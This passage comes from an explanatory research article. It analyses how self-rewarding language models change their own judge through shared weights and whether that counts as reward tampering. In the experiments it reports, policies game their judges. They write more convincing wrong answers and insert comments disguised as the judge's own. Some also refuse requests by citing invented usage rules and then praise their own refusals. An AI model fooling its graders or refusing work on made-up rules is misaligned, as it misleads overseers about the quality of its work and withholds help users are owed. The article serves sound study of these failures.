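The first part is the first-order harm, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. The total is positive, so the judge gets worse, for every step size below $2\gamma/(\beta\|\nabla\tilde L_{\mathrm{AQ}}\|^2)$. For example, with $\gamma=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and a gradient of length 1, the judge is guaranteed to get worse for step sizes below 0.02. Larger steps may or may not harm the judge.

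Both propositions are the first-order formula with a bound on its error, so it matters whether the alignment is positive or negative in practice. Zhu and colleagues measured mostly positive alignment for answer training with the oracle's labels, and negative alignment when they filled the batches with questions on which the judge was unreliable.

Zhu and colleagues note that wrong labels don't necessarily reverse the sign of the gradient. While the policy still equals its reference copy, swapping the winner and loser of a pair exactly reverses that pair's DPO gradient. If a random 20% of pairs are wrong, the average gradient is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one and points the same way. Random errors would have to affect more than half the pairs to reverse it. But a judge's errors are seldom random. If it consistently prefers long answers, for example, the wrong pairs all push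 in a similar direction, and they could outweigh the correct pairs at a much lower error rate in the weights that matter for judging.

The propositions cover one step on one fixed batch, so they leave out a second effect of the update: the policy starts to write different answers. Fidelity concerns those new answers, so it can fall even while the judge improves on the old ones. Zhu and colleagues also do not prove collapse. That would require showing that a worse judge corrupts the next update enough to make the judge worse again, round after round, which they leave to future work. They prove only that one round of this cycle can happen.

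### How far the first-order picture holds

The study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another goes by the name of learning dynamics. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the effect of one gradient step on the log probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs:

$$\Delta\log p(x_o) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

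The model trains on input $x_u$ with target $y_u$, and $x_o$ is the input where the effect is observed. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, which drives the update. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the network by comparing how their outputs change with each weight. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for what the model already predicts on $x_o$. In a self-judging model, $x_u$ would be a question and part of the policy's answer, and $x_o$ would be the judging prompt containing some fixed answer. Spillover then depends on how similar these two inputs are to the network, regardless of how similar they look to a reader.

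Several findings support this picture for the effect of training answers on other answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use it to suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts from the training answer to another. Ren also measured the effect of single updates by sampling eight answers to each of 40 mathematics questions, taking one training step with an enlarged learning rate, and checking how much more likely the correct answers had become. For most questions, their probability rose more when he left the wrong answers out of the update. Wrong answers often contain correct steps, and penalizing those steps also makes the correct answers that share them less likely.

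Ren approximated the gradient products from the model's predictions and internal representations to predict which questions this interference would affect most. For two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the ten questions with the highest predicted interference overlapped by 50% and 60% with the ten with the highest measured interference. Random rankings overlapped by 17.5% and 21.3%, so the approximation is useful but far from exact. A judging prompt differs more from an answer than two answers to the same question differ from each other, so its coupling to the answers may be weaker.

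The first-order picture also implies a symmetry, because a dot product is the same in either order. A small step on the answer loss should lower the judging loss by as much as an equal step on the judging loss lowers the answer loss. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that one-step influence is symmetric. Over whole training runs, however, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to verify answers improved the answers they generated, but training them to generate answers did not improve their ability to verify them.

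These results are compatible, since a full run takes many steps on changing data and the experiments measured performance, not the loss after one step. But the asymmetry suggests that the alignment at one step is a poor predictor of the result at the end of training. It also doesn't show how much the judge's scores moved. A judge that became more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike could be no more accurate than before and still have undergone *judge drift*, which is any change over training in the scores it gives to the same fixed answers.

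The approximation gets worse as the weights move further. In the two-answer example with $c=1$, a detached step of size 100 would take A's score to 0.946, while the formula predicts an impossible 1.19. Ren argues that the $\eta^2$ remainder is negligible over one or a few small steps, partly because developers usually limit the length of the gradient, but accepts that higher-order terms can matter in the long run. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. It uses regularization to encourage linear behaviour, and notes that fine-tuning does not always show such behaviour. The proofs in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also rely on the first-order approximation, and those about interactions between examples need a further assumption about $\mathcal{K}$.

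Some evidence suggests that this pattern persists beyond the first few steps. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If this also holds between answers and judging prompts, the prompts that training affects most at the start would tend to remain the most affected. The direction of the effect could still change, because it also depends on which answers the judge rewards.

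Adaptive optimizers cause a different problem. Adam, which Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments, rescales the update separately for each weight, so the weights do not move along the gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) describes early training with Adam using the sign of the gradient. The rescaling can reverse the spillover. Suppose there are two weights, the direction that improves the answers is (10, 1), and the gradient of a judge's score is (1, −5). Their dot product is 10 − 5 = 5, so a plain gradient step raises the score. A step that uses only the signs moves along (1, 1), which gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the score falls. The spillover formula still works if we replace $\eta g$ with the actual movement of the weights. But the two propositions describe plain gradient steps, and their condition on the gradients doesn't determine the effect of an Adam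 step.

Low-rank adapters such as LoRA also change the calculation, because only the adapter's weights count in the dot product. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* extends the first-order analysis to LoRA and bounds the difference between its $\mathcal{K}$ and that of full fine-tuning. The bound helps only where training is close to linear, and LoRA adds a source of nonlinearity because its weight update is the product of two matrices that are both trained. A developer who trains only an adapter but computes the dot product over all the weights can get the size of the spillover wrong, and possibly its sign.

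## What experiments attribute to a changed judge

A self-rewarding model's average score can rise during training because its answers have improved, because they have become better at fooling an unchanged judge, or because the judge has changed and would now score even the old answers higher. Each cause produces the same rising curve, and they can occur together. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a saved copy of the old judge and a source of correct verdicts from outside the model.

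### Scoring with both judges

In *crossed scoring*, the experimenter has the old judge score the new answers. Suppose a model's average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.85 over a round of training, and the old judge gives the new answers an average of 0.70. The old judge scored both sets of answers, so the new answers account for 0.10 of the rise. The remaining 0.15 is the difference between the two judges' scores for the same answers, so it comes from the change in the judge.

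It is worth giving the old answers to the new judge as well. Suppose it scores them 0.68:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| New judge | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The change in the judge adds 0.08 to the score on the old answers and 0.15 on the new ones, so the amount of the rise attributed to the judge depends on which answers the experimenter uses. If the judge had raised every score equally, the two figures would be the same. The larger increase on the new answers means that the judge's scoring has shifted especially in favour of the kind of answer the policy now writes.

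Crossed scoring does not show whether either part of the rise is deserved. Suppose each score is the share of answers that the judge approves. The 0.10 attributed to the policy may be real progress if the share of correct answers also rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but if that share stayed at 0.60, the new answers are only more convincing. Similarly, the 0.15 attributed to the judge may be a correction of the old judge's excessive strictness if 85% of the new answers are correct, but if only 70% are correct, the new judge approves at least 15 wrong answers in every hundred. Averages can agree by accident, so the outside labels have to be compared with the verdicts answer by answer.

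In the early test of judging described above, Yuan and colleagues had every model grade the same human-written answers, so the rise in agreement from 78.7% to 81.7% must come from a change in the judge. A model fine-tuned without any grading examples had reached only 65.1%, so those examples had a much larger effect than the two rounds of training on answers. The test measures only how the judge orders the answers, so it would not detect a judge that raised all its scores equally.

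Training the model directly as a judge can change its judgments more than spillover from policy training does. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that such training raised the judge's agreement with GPT-4 by up to 12.34 points over ordinary self-rewarding at the same iteration. An experiment meant to isolate spillover therefore has to leave out direct judge training.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) also has an old and a new judge rank the same answers. The judges are the previous round's model and the current model, and the current model writes the answers. Each judge scores an answer by the log probability it gives that answer, minus the log probability under a fixed reference copy. If the two rankings disagree, the method trains less confidently on the resulting preferences. Wang and colleagues use the comparison to filter out unreliable preferences, not to explain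 why a reward rose.

### Training with a live and a frozen judge

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how a changed judge affects training. They tested four open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on questions about general knowledge (from MMLU-Pro), reasoning (ARC) and safety (SafeRLHF). They used two training methods, CREAM and the loop of Yuan and colleagues. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per question and judged them, then trained on the resulting preference pairs with DPO.

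The training pairs contain only answers, so the model was not trained directly on judging. Zhu and colleagues used the judging loss $L_{\mathrm{SRF}}$ only to analyse gradients. Any change in the judge during the self-rewarding runs is therefore spillover from training on answers.

GPT-5 served as the outside evaluator. *Answer quality* is the average reward $o(x,y)$ that it gives to the policy's answers. The formula for self-reward fidelity combines this reward with the judge's own, $r_\theta(x,y)$:

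$$\mathrm{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\big].$$

Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the safety task the verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so fidelity is the share of answers on which the judge and GPT-5 agree. A model can have high fidelity even when its answers are poor. Before training, Qwen-3-4B had a fidelity of 78.5% on ARC but an answer quality of 32.2%. Fidelity can also fall because the policy's answers have changed, so a fall alone does not show that the judge has changed.

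Zhu and colleagues tested how much fidelity matters by flipping some of the judge's labels before training Llama-3.1-8B on the safety task. The judge initially agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers, so flipping 15% of the correct labels lowers the labels' fidelity to 0.85 × 84.8% = 72.1%. In other runs, they corrected wrong labels by flipping them.

With no labels flipped, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds, and with corrected labels it reached as much as 95.6%. Small amounts of added error had a large effect. Flipping 5% of the correct labels left a gain of 0.3 points, but flipping 10% led to a loss of 6.1 points and flipping 15% to a loss of 13.3. Flipping 80% reduced quality to 11.6%.

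Wrong labels would harm the policy under any judge, so these losses alone do not show that the judge contributed. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran each case again with a frozen judge. Both versions had the same first update, with the same questions, answers and flipped labels, and the researchers added no further errors after it. One version used the current model as its judge and the other used the initial model, while the policy continued to train and write new answers in both. The table shows the change in answer quality, in percentage points, from the end of the first round to the end of the third.

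| Fidelity of the first labels | Live judge | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, almost all of the harm came after the first update, which both versions shared. That update lowered quality by only about half a point, out of a total loss of 13.3 points with the live judge. The labels for the next two rounds had no artificial errors, yet quality fell by another 12.8 points when the updated model supplied them and by 0.1 points when the initial model did. The two versions differed only in the judge, so the 12.7-point difference is due to the change in the judge.

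With 17.0% bad labels, the labels directly caused much of the damage. Quality had dropped by about 29.5 points after the first update, before the live-judge and frozen-judge runs diverged. It then fell from about 60% to 11.6% with the live judge and to about 54% with the frozen one. Restoring the original judge did not repair the policy. That judge was fairly reliable on the original answers, nearly nine in ten of which were safe, but may have been less reliable on the much worse answers from the damaged policy.

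The control shows how much harm the changed judge did, but not how its verdicts changed. It may have become more lenient in general, or only towards certain kinds of unsafe answer. Crossed scoring would distinguish these cases. The 17.0% run gives a partial answer. Its final fidelity was 43.8%, so the judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 56.2% of answers. Only 11.6% of the answers were safe, so wrongly rejected safe answers can explain at most 11.6 points of this disagreement. The judge must therefore have approved at least half of the unsafe answers, or 44.6% of all answers.

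The experiment covers one model and one task. The loss at 67.8% fidelity is smaller than the loss at 72.1%, which suggests that the figures vary by a few points from run to run. The gaps between live and frozen judges are too large and consistent to be explained by this variation. However, randomly flipping labels is artificial, since a real judge tends to make similar mistakes on similar answers. In separate tests, Zhu and colleagues instead altered the training questions to mislead the judge. Quality fell in the first round with both judges, then kept falling with the live judge but stabilized with the frozen one.

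GPT-5 can be wrong too, so the results could in principle reflect its own preferences. Zhu and colleagues checked this in one of the altered-question tests by evaluating the results with Qwen3Guard, a safety model with 0.6 billion parameters. Final answer quality changed by at most one point.

### What happens without added errors

In ordinary training, without flipped labels or altered questions, a changing judge did not harm Llama-3.1-8B. Its answer quality reached 92.2% with the live judge and about 91.5% with the frozen one. Zhu and colleagues caution that such point estimates do not establish statistical significance, so the difference may be due to chance.

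Fidelity differed more, rising from 84.8% to 91.1% with the live judge and staying at 84.8% with the frozen one. Either better judging or greater leniency could produce this rise. A judge that called every answer safe would agree with GPT-5 whenever the answer was safe, so its fidelity would equal the answer quality. On the final answers it would score 92.2%, slightly higher than the live judge. To show that the judge had become more discerning, Zhu and colleagues would need to report its approval rates for safe and unsafe answers separately.

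Llama-3.2-3B did much worse. With the same method and no interference, its answer quality on the safety task fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. With CREAM, quality fell less, to 56.4%.

The difference between fidelity and quality gives a clue about the judge. For verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe", it can be written as

$$\mathrm{SRF} - \text{quality} = P(\text{unsafe and rejected}) - P(\text{safe and rejected}).$$

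At the start this was −16.8 points, so the judge was wrongly rejecting at least 16.8% of all answers. At the end it was −1.0 points. By then more than half of the answers were unsafe, but the judge still rejected slightly more safe answers than unsafe ones. Either it rejected almost nothing, or its rejections were no better than chance. Either way, it had stopped giving the policy useful guidance about safety.

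The judge's poor performance on the final answers does not prove that it had changed, because the initial judge might have done just as badly. Zhu and colleagues report no frozen-judge control for this model's collapse, but their other results offer some indirect evidence. When they restricted the parts of each update that would alter the judge's verdicts, the model finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. This suggests that changes in the judge contributed a good deal to the collapse, although the restriction also altered how the policy learned. Correcting at least 30% of the judge's wrong labels also improved answer quality for a round or two before it levelled off.

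Zhu and colleagues also estimated how updates affect judging on a fixed set of answers, which rules out any effect of new answers. They studied third-round runs of Llama-3.1-8B in which they removed half of the part of each update that would alter the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers. They then used gradients to predict whether the removed part would have brought the judge closer to GPT-5's verdicts. In ordinary training, 45.2% of the removed part, measured by squared length, would have helped the judge and 40.1% would have harmed it, with the rest unclear. When the training questions were ones that the judge tended to get wrong, about three quarters would have harmed it. Spillover thus seems to include both good and bad changes, and the quality of the labels affects which predominate.

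### Fooling a judge that stays the same

A policy can also raise its reward substantially without any change in the judge. Zhou showed this with a "hidden-anchor audit". The anchor is a check of the final answer against a known solution, and it is hidden from both the judge and the training process. As described earlier, the models passed their own judge more often without becoming more accurate, and the judge from before training also accepted more of their new wrong answers.

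The audit also allows a rough estimate of how much of the rise in the pass rate came from the answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose by 0.24. About four in five answers were wrong, so this would add about 0.19 to the pass rate, out of a total rise of 0.22. The comparison is approximate because Zhou measured the two quantities on samples of different sizes, but it leaves little of the rise for a change in the judge to explain.

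Judges that had no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers afterward. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. These judges' weights had not changed, so the answers must have become more convincing. A developer who has not saved the old judge could use the same test. If the reward had risen only because the judge changed, unrelated judges would accept the old and new answers at similar rates.

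Zhou also trained a policy with the same algorithm and data but rewarded it for matching the known solution. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from preference training itself. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

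In Zhou's experiments, the policy and the judge were still the same model during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a separate, frozen judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This Google DeepMind paper is mainly about debate, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge decides, but its baseline has no critic. A policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solves competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges whether each answer is correct. The reward is the average of eight such verdicts.

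In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the policy had room to improve. Kenton and colleagues also found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers fell steadily. This fall could come only from the policy's new answers, but it would have looked very much like judge drift if the judge had shared weights with the policy.

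The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, again with no change in its weights. A judge can therefore behave quite differently late in training only because it is reading different text. Showing that the judge itself has changed requires testing its earlier and later versions on the same answers.

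Flat accuracy does not always mean that the policy is fooling the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares policies trained on a judge's approval with policies trained on correct labels. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy stayed flat under the judge but rose by 5.4 points with correct labels, so the judge's reward caused the lack of improvement. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable gain with either reward in 150 steps, so its flat accuracy is not evidence about the judge.

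An outside evaluator like GPT-5 can also score successful deception as real progress. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against separate judges and scored the policies with a stronger model. With simpler judges, the training reward rose while the stronger model's scores fell, as in the other experiments. With judges that reasoned before scoring, both rose, but partly because the policies had learned to refuse requests by citing invented usage rules and then praise their own refusals, which the stronger model also rewarded. Such errors are less of a danger in mathematics, where the correct answer is known.

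These results also limit what we can conclude about safety from the frozen-judge control. In a blog post about the debate study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that every policy they trained directly on a language model's verdicts, without a critic, learned to fool the judge. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. Zhu and colleagues' frozen judge held up well at moderate fidelity, but the run lasted only two further rounds of DPO with a small learning rate. Freezing the judge removed the harm from a changing judge, but a longer run might still have taught the policy to exploit the frozen judge's fixed mistakes.

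## Whether the change in the judge counts as reward function tampering

Zhu and colleagues showed that training on answers can damage a judge that nobody was training. Calling this tampering suggests that the system was working to corrupt its own grading, which their experiment does not show, but the main formal definition of reward function tampering requires less than that.

### Implemented and intended reward functions

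Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reward functions. The *implemented* function computes the reward that the agent actually receives, and is typically a program on a nearby computer. The *intended* function would encourage exactly the task that the designers have in mind. Both have the form $R(S;\Theta)$, where $S$ is the state of the world and the parameters $\Theta$ determine what the function rewards. At time $t$, the received reward and the intended reward are

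$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

The intended parameters $\Theta_*$ stay the same. The implemented ones can change from step to step, with probabilities

$$P(\Theta_{t+1}\mid\Theta_t,\Theta_*,S_t,A_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the agent's action. $\Theta_*$ appears here because a user who knows what they want may correct the implemented function, and $A_t$ appears because the agent may influence it too.

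The implemented reward function may be wrong at first. The designers assume certain conditions under which they hope it will match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically, these are that the agent doesn't change the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action combinations. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

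This definition does not require intention or a gain in reward. Everitt and colleagues bring up gains in reward only when they describe the tampering *problem*, which is that an agent may receive more reward by tampering than by doing its task. A system could therefore meet the definition without having the problem.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at each step is

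$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the implemented function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, both reward parameters change to their intended values. Each parameter also has its own square on the board, and the parameter switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps there. The designers' conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or visit the parameter squares.

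An agent that simply maximizes its reward breaks these conditions. It sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, while the intended reward is −1.

Changing the parameters is an *instrumental goal* for this agent, because it can change them and doing so would increase its reward. A causal influence diagram helps to find such goals. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and it has separate symbols for the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximizes and everything else. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that variable to a reward. In the gridworld, the agent can earn reward by moving a diamond, represented by the path $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$, or by changing what the function rewards, represented by $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$.

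If no such path exists, the diagram rules out an instrumental goal. There may be no such goal even if a path exists, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The agent would have no reason to change such a function, and a judge that approves every answer is one.

### Changing the function, its input or neither

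An agent can also leave the reward function alone and tamper with its *input*. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to that input, like taping pictures to a camera lens. The function still rewards diamonds, but its information about where they are is false.

An agent can game a reward function without changing the function or its input, by reaching a state that the function mistakenly rewards highly. Zhou's policies gamed their judge this way when they learned to write more convincing wrong answers. In the debate study, the policy that inserted comments written as if by the judge arguably came closer to input tampering, since it disguised its own text as part of the evaluation. Freezing the judge prevents neither behavior, because neither requires changing the judge.

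A model that writes its own grade is harder to classify. If the reward function is the rule that the reward equals whatever grade the model writes, the rule never changes and the model controls its input. Africa and Ting take this view and describe wireheading as tampering with the observation channel. But if the reward function is the model's way of grading, reinforcing high grades changes the function itself. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity. Whether an agent has tampered depends partly on which part of its environment we interpret as the reward function, and an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards does not determine which part that is.

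### Self-judging in the same terms

In a self-judging model, the parameters $\Theta_t$ are the shared weights, which act as a reward function when the model receives the judging prompt. The action is the answer that the policy samples, and the judge scores the question and answer together. The sampled answers influence the next reward function through the optimizer:

$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t + \eta\, g(y_1,\dots,y_n;\Theta_t),$$

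where $g$ is the policy gradient computed from the answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and their scores.

This formula does not contain $\Theta_*$. Unlike the gridworld, a loop without outside labels has no user who can correct the reward function, so any information the model has about the intended function must already be in its starting weights.

Everitt and colleagues treat the agent as free to choose its actions, and the reward parameters as something it acts on. In a self-judging model, the same weights determine both the answers and the judgments, and the optimizer changes those weights. Writing an answer is therefore less like stepping on a parameter square than like taking a step after which someone else adjusts the parameters by a fixed rule.

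The two settings also differ in which rewards count. The gridworld agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over many steps, so changing $\Theta_2$ benefits it through $R_2$ and later rewards. A language model's episode often ends with its answer, and the update then uses only the current judge's score of that answer. The answer still changes the judge, which scores later answers, so the chain $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$ exists, but the training step gives the first answer no credit for $R_2$.

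### Tampering by outcome

If only the outcome matters, a change in the judge is tampering when it breaks the conditions the developers relied on. This reading is closest to the wording of the definition. Not every change in the judge is tampering under this reading, so to classify a change we need to know what the developers assumed.

The same training run can count as tampering or not, depending on what the developers assumed about the judge. If they assumed that training on answers would leave the judge unchanged, any spillover violates that assumption, even if it makes the judge more accurate. Yuan and colleagues instead hoped that the judge would improve along with the policy, so they wanted the small gains they measured. A developer could also require only that the judge stay accurate, but then calling a change tampering adds little to saying that the judge got worse. A more useful requirement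 is one that developers can check before the damage occurs, such as a minimum accuracy for the labels in each batch.

An outcome test also counts accidental tampering, because it doesn't measure why the agent changed the feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. They recorded tampering whenever the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed threshold. An agent that learned from the feedback stored in the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes. Another agent learned directly from the true rewards, so moving the blocks could not help it, but it still tampered in 6% of episodes.

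*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses "tampering" for an effect that does not require the model to be aware of its training. In RLHF, the model being trained writes the answers that people or other models compare, so its habits can shape what the reward model learns. Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, an answer with "AI" beat one without it, while the reverse happened in 0.12%.

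A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the keyword "AI" itself. Between two answers with otherwise similar content, it preferred the one with the keyword in 76.9% of cases, although GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it in 79.4% of a similar set. Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Judged by outcome, the model had corrupted its reward function just by writing as it had learned to write.

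The keyword also became more common when Hahm and colleagues generated several answers and had an independent, unbiased reward model pick the best. The reward model did not change; it picked better answers, which happened to contain the keyword. "Alignment tampering" thus includes some cases in which a reward function changed and others in which training or selection only amplified an existing correlation. This distinction matters for a self-judging model because freezing the judge can prevent only the first kind.

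### Tampering by incentive

On a stricter reading, a change in the judge is tampering only if the system stands to gain from it. The system does not gain when the reward is detached and comes from the current judge, because the judge scores each answer before the update and the update does not alter that score. Two answers with equal scores get equal credit, even if training on one of them would make the judge far more lenient.

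This depends on the reward covering a single round. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the system loses 100 points on the first step. After that he likes the content, and the system gains 100 points on every further step. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Similarly, if developers credited an answer with the scores that the model gave itself over the following rounds, the model would gain reward by changing the judge.

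The judge can be harmed even if the policy has no incentive to tamper with it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an environment *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily harm it, and *stable* if side effects of other actions are unlikely to harm it. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something manipulable protects it only if it is also stable.

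Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in the topics it shows them. Removing the incentive to influence users slowed the drift in their preferences but did not stop it. Even a system that recommended topics at random caused some drift.

They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for things that designers can isolate, such as implementations of reward functions. This is plausible for a program on a separate computer, which seldom changes just because an agent did its job, but not for a judge that shares weights with the policy. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, changes in the judge caused most of the harm, although nothing rewarded the model for making them.

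A policy can also exploit a change that it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. With no incentive to move the person, the agent takes the long way. But if it accidentally pushes the person into the river, it then takes the short path. Similarly, if spillover makes a live judge too generous towards long answers, the next update will favour long answers, even though earlier updates did not optimise for that generosity.

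### Tampering by agency

In everyday language, tampering is deliberate. For a model, this would mean that the policy represents how its answers will affect its training and chooses them for that effect. For example, it might write flattering or evasive answers because it predicts that training on them will make its judge more lenient.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) offers a test that does not require looking inside the model. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Only a system that adapts in this way can be trying to bring about a result. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

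We can apply the test to the earlier two-answer example, where the constant $c$ determines how the shared weight affects the judge. With a detached reward, one step raises the probability of answer A from 0.500 to 0.549 whether $c$ is 1 or −1, so the update does not adapt to its effect on the judge. With the direct term included, the update does adapt to this effect, and the probability becomes 0.663 for $c=1$ and 0.430 for $c=-1$. When $c=-1$, a higher shared weight would lower A's score, so the update reduces that weight, even though this makes the judge's preferred answer less likely.

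Over many steps, the detached runs also come to depend on $c$, because the changed scores affect later updates. But each step still responds only to the current scores. With $c=-1$, training keeps lowering A's score until the judge no longer prefers A, which we would not expect from a process aimed at raising its scores.

In the run with the direct term, the training process adapts, not the policy. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues likewise treat reinforcement learning as a whole as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy does not adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. A language model might be an exception, since it can read about its circumstances in the prompt. Researchers could test this by truthfully telling a model whether a live or a frozen judge will grade its answers, and checking whether its answers differ between the two cases. None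 of the self-judging experiments described so far did this, so they provide no evidence of tampering by a policy acting as an agent, and they do not rule it out for more capable models.

### Four cases

The three readings agree about some forms of self-judging and disagree about others:

| | By outcome | By incentive | By agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reinforces the model's own grade | Yes, if grades were meant to track quality | Yes | Not shown |
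| Training follows the direct gradient term | Yes, if the judge becomes less accurate | Yes | Not shown |
| Spillover from a detached reward harms the judge | Yes, if developers relied on its accuracy | No | Not shown |
| Planned joint training improves the judge | No | No, if outside labels train the judge | No |

When a model's own grade is its reward, a high grade is rewarded immediately, whatever the answer. With the direct term, no single answer is rewarded for changing the judge, but the update as a whole moves the weights in a direction that raises the scores. Both are tampering by incentive, even if the policy understands nothing about its training.

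Planned joint training can change the judge more than spillover does, so we cannot use the size of the change to decide whether it is tampering. We cannot use the causal diagram either, because the answers influence the next judge in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. The system's influence can seem desirable when a different story is attached to the same mathematics, so the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

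A judge that becomes more lenient raises the same question. The smallest Llama model's judge was too strict at the start, so some added leniency would have been an improvement. We need a standard from outside the training loop to tell whether a change corrects the judge or corrupts it. Developers should choose that standard before training, or they can claim afterwards that they intended any drift.

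The readings differ most clearly on harmful spillover, which meets the formal definition if the developers relied on the judge's accuracy. I would call it "unincentivized tampering," a clumsy but accurate term, because "tampering" alone suggests a motive that a detached reward does not create.

### Incentives that need no intention

Harmful spillover looks more like tampering under another definition of "incentive". Uesato and colleagues define incentives by what a learning algorithm tends to produce, without assuming that it maximizes any particular function. They note that it can be hard to tell which function an algorithm maximizes, if any. Two versions of one of their algorithms used the same feedback but converged to different behaviour.

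Two definitions assess the policy against the user's true approval of each action. An algorithm has aligned *update incentives* if, in every situation, its expected update does not lower the expected true approval. It has aligned *convergence incentives* if the policies it produces converge to one that maximizes true approval. Whether an algorithm satisfies either definition does not depend on the policy's knowledge or goals.

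The two-answer example shows how sharing weights can affect update incentives and convergence incentives differently. Suppose A is the better answer. With $c=0$, the judge stays fixed, every update makes A more likely, and A's probability approaches 1, so both kinds of incentive are aligned. With $c=-1$, every update still makes A more likely or leaves it where it is, so the update incentives remain aligned. But changes to the shared weight gradually remove the judge's initially correct preference for A, so learning stops while B is still fairly likely, and the convergence incentives are misaligned.

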